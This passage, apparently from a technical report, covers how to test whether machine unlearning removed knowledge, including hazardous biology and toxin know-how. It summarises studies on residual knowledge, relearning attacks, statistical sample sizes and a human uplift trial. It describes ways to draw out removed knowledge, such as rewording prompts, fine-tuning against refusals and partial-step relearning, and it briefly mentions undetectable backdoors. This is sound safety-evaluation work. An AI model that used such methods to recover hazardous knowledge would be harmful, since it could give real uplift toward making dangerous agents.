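An adversary can win the game without finding any hazardous knowledge. In the proof above, it recognizes the unlearned model's weights but doesn't extract any facts from them. If the developer had published the random choices used in retraining, the adversary could recognize the reference in the same way. So a tester who can tell the models apart still has to find out what distinguishes the candidate from the reference, and whether it would help anyone make Q.

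A score below the reference's can also show that a candidate doesn't match it. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) measured this using Llama-3 8B, a language model that correctly answered about 66 percent of 1,051 questions about 50 famous people. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false facts about the same people, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, and tried three unlearning methods to remove the passages' influence. The original model serves as the reference, so nobody has to retrain a model to get one.

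In one setting, the false passages lowered accuracy to 46 percent. Negative preference optimization, which treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer, raised it to 63 percent. Gradient ascent instead lowered it further, to 35 percent.

A test that checked only whether the false answers were gone would show little difference between preference optimization and gradient ascent. On questions that the reference answered correctly but the model got wrong because of the false passages, preference optimization removed the false answer in 94 percent of cases and gradient ascent in 88 percent. But preference optimization restored the correct answer in 73 percent of cases, while gradient ascent did so in only 21 percent and mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

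A one-sided definition allows a candidate to reveal less than its reference, so gradient ascent's result is not a security failure. The result does mean that the model is far from what it would have been without the passages, and that anyone who has the reference can easily distinguish the model from it.

Even preference optimization did not reproduce the reference. Its average was within 2.5 points of the reference's, but it left more than a quarter of the spoiled answers unrestored, so it must also have answered some questions correctly that the reference got wrong. Testers should compare the models question by question, because models with similar averages can get different questions right.

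The experiment was also easier than removing knowledge that a model picked up early in training, because the model learned the false passages last, and both that training and the unlearning changed only a small set of added weights. In a harsher version, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in ordinary encyclopedia passages with the names of five of the people. Accuracy on questions about these five fell from 67 to 31 percent, and none of the three methods raised it above 33 percent.

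### Testing close variants

Some differences appear only when testers slightly change the forgotten material. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made an image classifier unlearn half of the images in one CIFAR-10 class. They then made 100 noisy copies of each of these images and compared how often the unlearned model and a retrained model recognized the copies. If the unlearned model recognizes more copies of an image, it has what they call residual knowledge of that image. With noise too small for a person to notice, the model had residual knowledge of more than 7 percent of the unlearned images.

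Two methods that trained the model further on only the retained images left almost as much residual knowledge as the original model had. Gradient ascent and selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the weights most involved with the forget set, failed in the opposite direction by making the model worse than the retrained one at recognizing even the unaltered images.

Hsu and colleagues also propose a method, RURK, which trains the model not to recognize slightly altered copies of the removed images. The resulting model closely matched the retrained model for the smallest changes, but recognized fewer copies than the retrained model when the changes were larger. That gap is acceptable under a one-sided definition, though it would help a tester in the guessing game.

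The 7 percent is hard to interpret because the researchers measured residual knowledge on fixed pairs, each with one unlearned and one retrained model. Comparing the retrained model with a second retrained model would show how much disagreement is normal.

For a language model, the closest equivalent is to reword a question, translate it or change its spelling, as in the earlier example of a model that passed in romanized Hindi and failed in Hindi script. Testers should try every variant on both models, because a wording that gets the temperature for Q from the candidate may also get it from the reference.

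### Checking that the tester is good enough

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) uses a different game. The tester gets a single unlearned model and some examples, and must decide whether the examples come from the forget set or from a test set not used in training. A retrained model was trained on neither set, so it should not help the tester tell them apart.

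However, the two sets may differ by chance. Say set A has clearer photographs than set B, and the tester tends to mistake clear photographs for forgotten ones. Even with a retrained model, the tester might answer "forget set" for 70 percent of A and 50 percent of B. If A is the forget set, this looks like an advantage of 0.2. To correct for this, Tu and colleagues run the game a second time with the roles of the sets reversed, and average the two results. The tester scores +0.2 in one game and −0.2 in the other, so the average is zero, which is the correct score for a retrained model.

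They rate an unlearning method by subtracting the largest advantage they find from 1. In an experiment that removed a tenth of an image classifier's training data, retraining scored 0.993. Selective synaptic dampening scored 0.888, the highest score of any method except retraining. But a model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.587. The researchers attribute this partly to the weakness of current attacks.

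Testers should therefore always run their test on the original model too. If they cannot find the knowledge there, failing to find it in the candidate is only weak evidence that the candidate lacks it.

Claims that a model matches its reference also need more than one kind of test, because a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Selective synaptic dampening did badly in Hsu and colleagues' comparison, where it misclassified 66 percent of the removed images and the retrained model misclassified 9 percent. The experiment in which it did well on another measure removed different images, so the two results are not directly comparable.

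This game works better for individual records than for know-how. If testers divide the papers on Q at random between the forget set and the test set, both sets will explain the same chemistry. A model that can still explain how to make Q may then perform equally well on both, which would give the tester no advantage and let the model pass.

### Comparing how fast the models relearn

Testers who have the weights can fine-tune both models with the same data and settings and compare how quickly they learn the removed subject. If the candidate learns much faster, its weights probably still contain something useful that its answers did not reveal.

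Hsu and colleagues include this test in their CIFAR-10 experiment. They counted how many passes (epochs) through the removed images each model needed before its error on them was nearly as low as the original model's. The table compares these counts with the average difference from the retrained model on four ordinary measures of accuracy and resistance to membership attacks. The numbers are averages over three runs.

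| Model | Difference on ordinary measures | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 17.3 |
| RURK | 2.65 points | More than 30 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.71 points | 1 |
| SCRUB | 4.84 points | More than 30 |
| Noisy gradient descent | 6.27 points | 20.7 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 20.65 points | 7.3 |

NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the removed images with normal training on the rest, relearned the removed images in a single epoch, even though it looks as good as RURK on the ordinary measures. Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The retrained model's relearning time had a standard deviation of 6.65 epochs, so with three runs, even the difference between 17.3 and 7.3 epochs could be due to chance.

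These are image classifiers, but relearning also revealed differences between language models in the 2025 experiments by Lee and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues, described earlier.

If the fine-tuning documents contain the answers that testers later ask for, both models can learn them there, and the test mostly measures how fast they memorize. Training on some facts and asking about others is more informative. For example, testers could fine-tune both models on the first five steps for making the toxin Q and then ask about the last five. If only the candidate can supply them, they were probably already in its weights. Training on harmless chemistry is also useful because it supplies none of the steps.

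Testers should also try several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. A developer may have made a candidate resistant to one rate, and an attacker can choose another. Testers should do several runs at each rate, since the order of the documents can affect the result.

The test produces two curves showing how often each model succeeds after a given amount of training, which we can compare with the definition's budgets. If the candidate reaches a 5 percent success rate after 200 steps and the reference after 2,000, an attacker needs a tenth as many steps with the candidate. The candidate passes at this success rate if the definition allows the simulator ten times as many training steps as the adversary, and fails if it allows only twice as many. A candidate that learns more slowly than its reference also passes.

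### How many trials a test needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the number of independent games that testers need to estimate a guessing rate:

n = ln(2/α) / (2t²)

Here t is the margin of error and α is the risk that the true rate lies outside it. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, both are 0.05 and n is about 740. The advantage changes twice as fast as the guessing rate, so its margin of error is twice as large, 0.1.

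With 128 trials, as in the experiments on computational unlearning, Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious margin of 12 points. More precise methods reduce this to about 8.5 points near a rate of 60 percent, which is just small enough to rule out pure guessing.

For hazardous knowledge, testers will more often compare success rates. In the invented example from an earlier section, the candidate succeeded in 6 percent of attempts and the domain-ablated model in 3 percent. Testers need about 750 attempts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, if they accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With 100 attempts per model, they would miss the difference more than four times out of five.

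Showing that a candidate stays within a tolerance can take many more attempts than detecting a large difference. The last two rows of this table assume that both models have a true success rate of 3 percent. The tests in those rows have a 5 percent chance of passing a candidate that is exactly at the limit and an 80 percent chance of passing a good one.

| What testers want to do | Number needed |
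|---|---|
| Estimate a guessing rate to within 5 points | 740 games |
| Estimate a guessing rate to within 1 point | 18,400 games |
| Detect a difference between 6 and 3 percent | 750 attempts per model |
| Show that the candidate is less than 2 points above the reference | 900 attempts per model |
| Show that the candidate is less than 1 point above the reference | 3,600 attempts per model |

Testers must also not use the same data to find a difference and to measure it. If they try 20 useless scores, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will seem to work. They can search freely on one set of attempts, but should then choose a method and measure it on new attempts.

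Querying each reference model more times cannot make up for training too few of them. Suppose references from the same recipe have an average success rate of 3 percent, but random choices in training make their individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If testers train one reference and query it 75,000 times, they learn that model's success rate almost exactly, but their estimate of the recipe's average still has a typical error of 1.5 points. If they train ten references and query each 75 times, the typical error falls to about 0.8 points, with one hundredth as many queries.

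The guessing game also needs a new pair of models for each of its 740 games. Any two trained networks have different weights, so a tester who has once seen a pair with its labels can recognize it every time. Training that many models is feasible for small image classifiers but impractical for large language models.

A developer can make the narrower claim that one particular candidate reveals no more than one particular reference. Attempts on that pair are then enough to test the claim. But the developer must name the reference before the test, or they could train several and pick the one that happens to reveal the most about Q.

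### Trials with people

People can also play the adversary, which is the most realistic way to measure uplift. But testers can't have the same person use both models, because someone who learns a technique with the candidate will still know it when they try the reference. Testers have to assign people at random to two groups, one for each model, and compare the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks modeled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models, and the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google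 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

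This result does not rule out uplift from language models. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with only the internet is 6.6 percent, the rate with language models could plausibly be from 1.6 to 17 percent.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. So few participants succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. If "no significant difference" were enough to certify a model, a developer could get it certified by testing fewer people.

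Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models had a success rate of 68.8 percent at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent for the other group. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, the researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The interval for this estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5 percent.

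To certify that uplift is small, a developer needs an equivalence test. Before the trial, they choose the largest acceptable uplift. For safety, only the upper end of the plausible range matters, so the candidate passes only if that end is below the limit. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, neither result from this trial would pass, since 2.62 is above 2.

Such a trial has to be large when success is rare. Suppose the true success rate is 6 percent in both groups. With the same error risks as in the table, testers need about 400 people per group to rule out a doubling, and about 1,750 per group to rule out a rise of two percentage points. They can use fewer people by measuring a more common outcome, such as completing an intermediate step, but they have to show that the step matters for the hazardous task.

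Sloppy work also tends to help the candidate pass an equivalence test, because the groups become more alike when people drop out or break the rules. In an ordinary trial, this makes a real effect harder to find, so researchers have a reason to prevent it.

In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. Four people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Among those who attended regularly, 79.7 percent of the group with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group, a significant difference. A claim of equivalence should hold both for everyone in the trial and for those who followed the rules.

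The participants may not have got all the help the models could give. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40 percent never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested are also now more than a year old.

The trial used the internet as its reference, so it measured help beyond public information. To test whether removing documents about Q worked, testers would need a group that uses the domain-ablated model.

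### What a test report must state

Because the verdict depends on the reference and on the testers' effort, testers should publish:

- which reference they used, how its developer built it, how many versions they tested and how often each one succeeded
- whether the adversary could see answers, probabilities or weights, whether it could fine-tune the models, and whether it had the original model or earlier releases
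- the adversary's and the simulator's budgets for prompts, computing time and working hours, and the notes and training documents each side started with
- how they tried to draw out knowledge from each model, including any training against refusals, and what the same methods found in the original model
- who judged the outputs, by what criteria, and whether the judges knew which model had produced them
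- the tolerance they chose before the test, and the measured difference with its margin of error

Efficient testers who find nothing cannot rule out behavior that someone has deliberately hidden. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* cites earlier work on planting undetectable backdoors in models.
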